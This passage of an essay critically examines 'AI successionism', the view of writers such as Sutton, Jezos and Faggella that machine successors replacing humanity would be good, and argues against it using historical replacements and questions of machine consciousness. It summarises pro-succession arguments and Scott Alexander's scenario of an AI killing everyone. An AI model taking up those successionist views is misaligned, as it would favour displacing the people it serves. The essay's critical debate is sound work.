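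The table sets out what each writer claims about succession and what connects the history to the claim.

| Writer | What history shows | Claim about succession | Bridge premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Energy flow per gram and order have risen | None; technology joins life | More opportunities for people are good |
| Smart | Leading systems use ever fewer resources | Denser, non-biological intelligence will lead | None needed for a prediction |
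| Sutton | Dust, stars, life, then design | It will happen, and people should welcome it | Missing |
| Jezos and bayeslord | Matter captures ever more free energy | It is good, and people should speed it up | People should follow the "will of the universe" |
| Chu | Evolution goes beyond each species | It is humanity's purpose | People owe loyalty to cosmic creativity |
| Faggella | Life has gained ever more powers | It is good if the successor is worthy | Consciousness and potentia matter more than species |

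An October 2025 essay, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that such ideas spread because they relieve the tension people feel when they build a technology they consider dangerous. Those people can believe that being replaced by it would be progress. That explanation may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, since a comforting belief can still be correct.

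### Additions and replacements

Even if we accept that people should continue the pattern of cosmic history, we still have to ask whether that pattern is one of replacement. Stars went on shining after life began, and bacteria are still among the most common living things, billions of years after more complicated cells appeared. Chaisson, who thinks that people and machines might coexist, warns against reading his diagram of cosmic history as a chain in which lower forms turn into higher ones. He writes that its arrow of time "points toward nothing in particular", and that primitive organisms do not change directly into advanced ones any more than galaxies change into stars.

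Still, new arrivals have often destroyed something.

| New arrival | What remained | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier elements and rocky planets | Most stars | Many of the massive stars that made the elements |
| Bacteria that release oxygen | Bacteria that live away from oxygen | Probably many kinds that oxygen poisoned |
| Modern humans | Most other animals | Neanderthals, mammoths and giant elk |
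| Tractors and cars | Horses for sport and company | Most working horses |

In The Technium's *The Most Powerful Force in the World*, Kelly himself writes that early humans' hunting tools enabled them to kill off animals such as mammoths and giant elk, which changed whole ecosystems. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and only about 3 million by 1960.

Broad kinds of thing have mostly survived, while particular species and occupations have often vanished when a newcomer competed with them or preyed on them. Humanity is one species, so the survival of bacteria as a whole gives little reassurance that humans would survive. Survival also depends on whether the newcomer needs what came before it. Kelly gives the example of an eagle that eats 100 trout a year, which eat 10,000 grasshoppers, which eat a million blades of grass. An eagle that got rid of the grass would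 soon starve. Machines now need people to build and power them, but they might not if they ran their own mines, factories and power stations.

The history therefore gives some reason to worry that machines could displace people, but no reason to think that they should. Sutton suggested to Patel that we might be like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*, but modern humans as a species did not descend from Neanderthals. The two shared an ancestor and sometimes interbred before the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago. Their replacement by modern humans is the closest precedent for succession, and Neanderthals would have had good reason to prevent it.

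Jezos and bayeslord argue that human intelligence would never have emerged if every earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". But a fork adds a new lineage without ending the old one. The lineages that led to humans and chimpanzees split, and both species are alive today. Likewise, in Faggella's torch metaphor, lighting a second torch from the first does not put the first one out.

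If complexity or variety is what matters, keeping humanity alongside its successors looks better than replacing it. Jezos and bayeslord themselves say that variance is key to adaptability, which is hard to reconcile with giving up the only technological species we know of.

The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilization could leave the whole planet to humans and other animals and still collect almost all of that light. This weakens the strongest argument for replacing people, which is that they take up resources a better mind could use. Such a civilization might take the Earth anyway, which would be a reason to expect replacement and also to try to prevent it.

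### A successor without experience

A successor could be far more complex than humanity and feel nothing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines an unconscious AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It makes no art and does science only to improve its paperclip technology. Such a system could be extremely intricate, and it would capture far more free energy than people ever have, so it would count as a great success if energy capture were the measure.

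Jezos and bayeslord answer that "zombie" intelligences are not a worry, because conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage. They offer no evidence for this. Competition selects machines only for what they do, so an unconscious machine that did the same work with the same resources would be at no disadvantage. Consciousness may well be useful to animals, but engineers might achieve the same results in another way, just as they built aircraft that fly without flapping. Jezos and bayeslord also suggest that consciousness arises by itself above a certain level of intelligence. This fits poorly with their first answer, because there would then be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious machines to outcompete.

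Sutton and Patel do not mention consciousness when they discuss succession. Sutton's four stages would be complete even if the designed entities had no inner life, so his pride in them does not seem to depend on their having one. Chu needs his Cosmic Beings to be self-conscious, because he treats the loss of self-conscious life as the tragedy they would help to avoid. But the general pattern of rising complexity does not ensure that they would be self-conscious.

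Faggella's solution is to require that successors be conscious. One of his guests, the cosmologist Martin Rees, takes a similar position in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. This is a much better answer because it rules out unconscious machines, however complex. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a mistake could be permanent if people had already stepped aside.

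Consciousness is not enough either, because a conscious successor might be miserable, or cruel to other conscious beings. Even a happy and kind one would not automatically be entitled to replace us, just as a family's happiness does not entitle it to a less happy family's house. In another episode of Faggella's series, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents an alternative in which the successor is a wiser civilization that uses AI, rather than an AI that takes over. People could take part in that future without having to decide now which machines deserve to inherit it.
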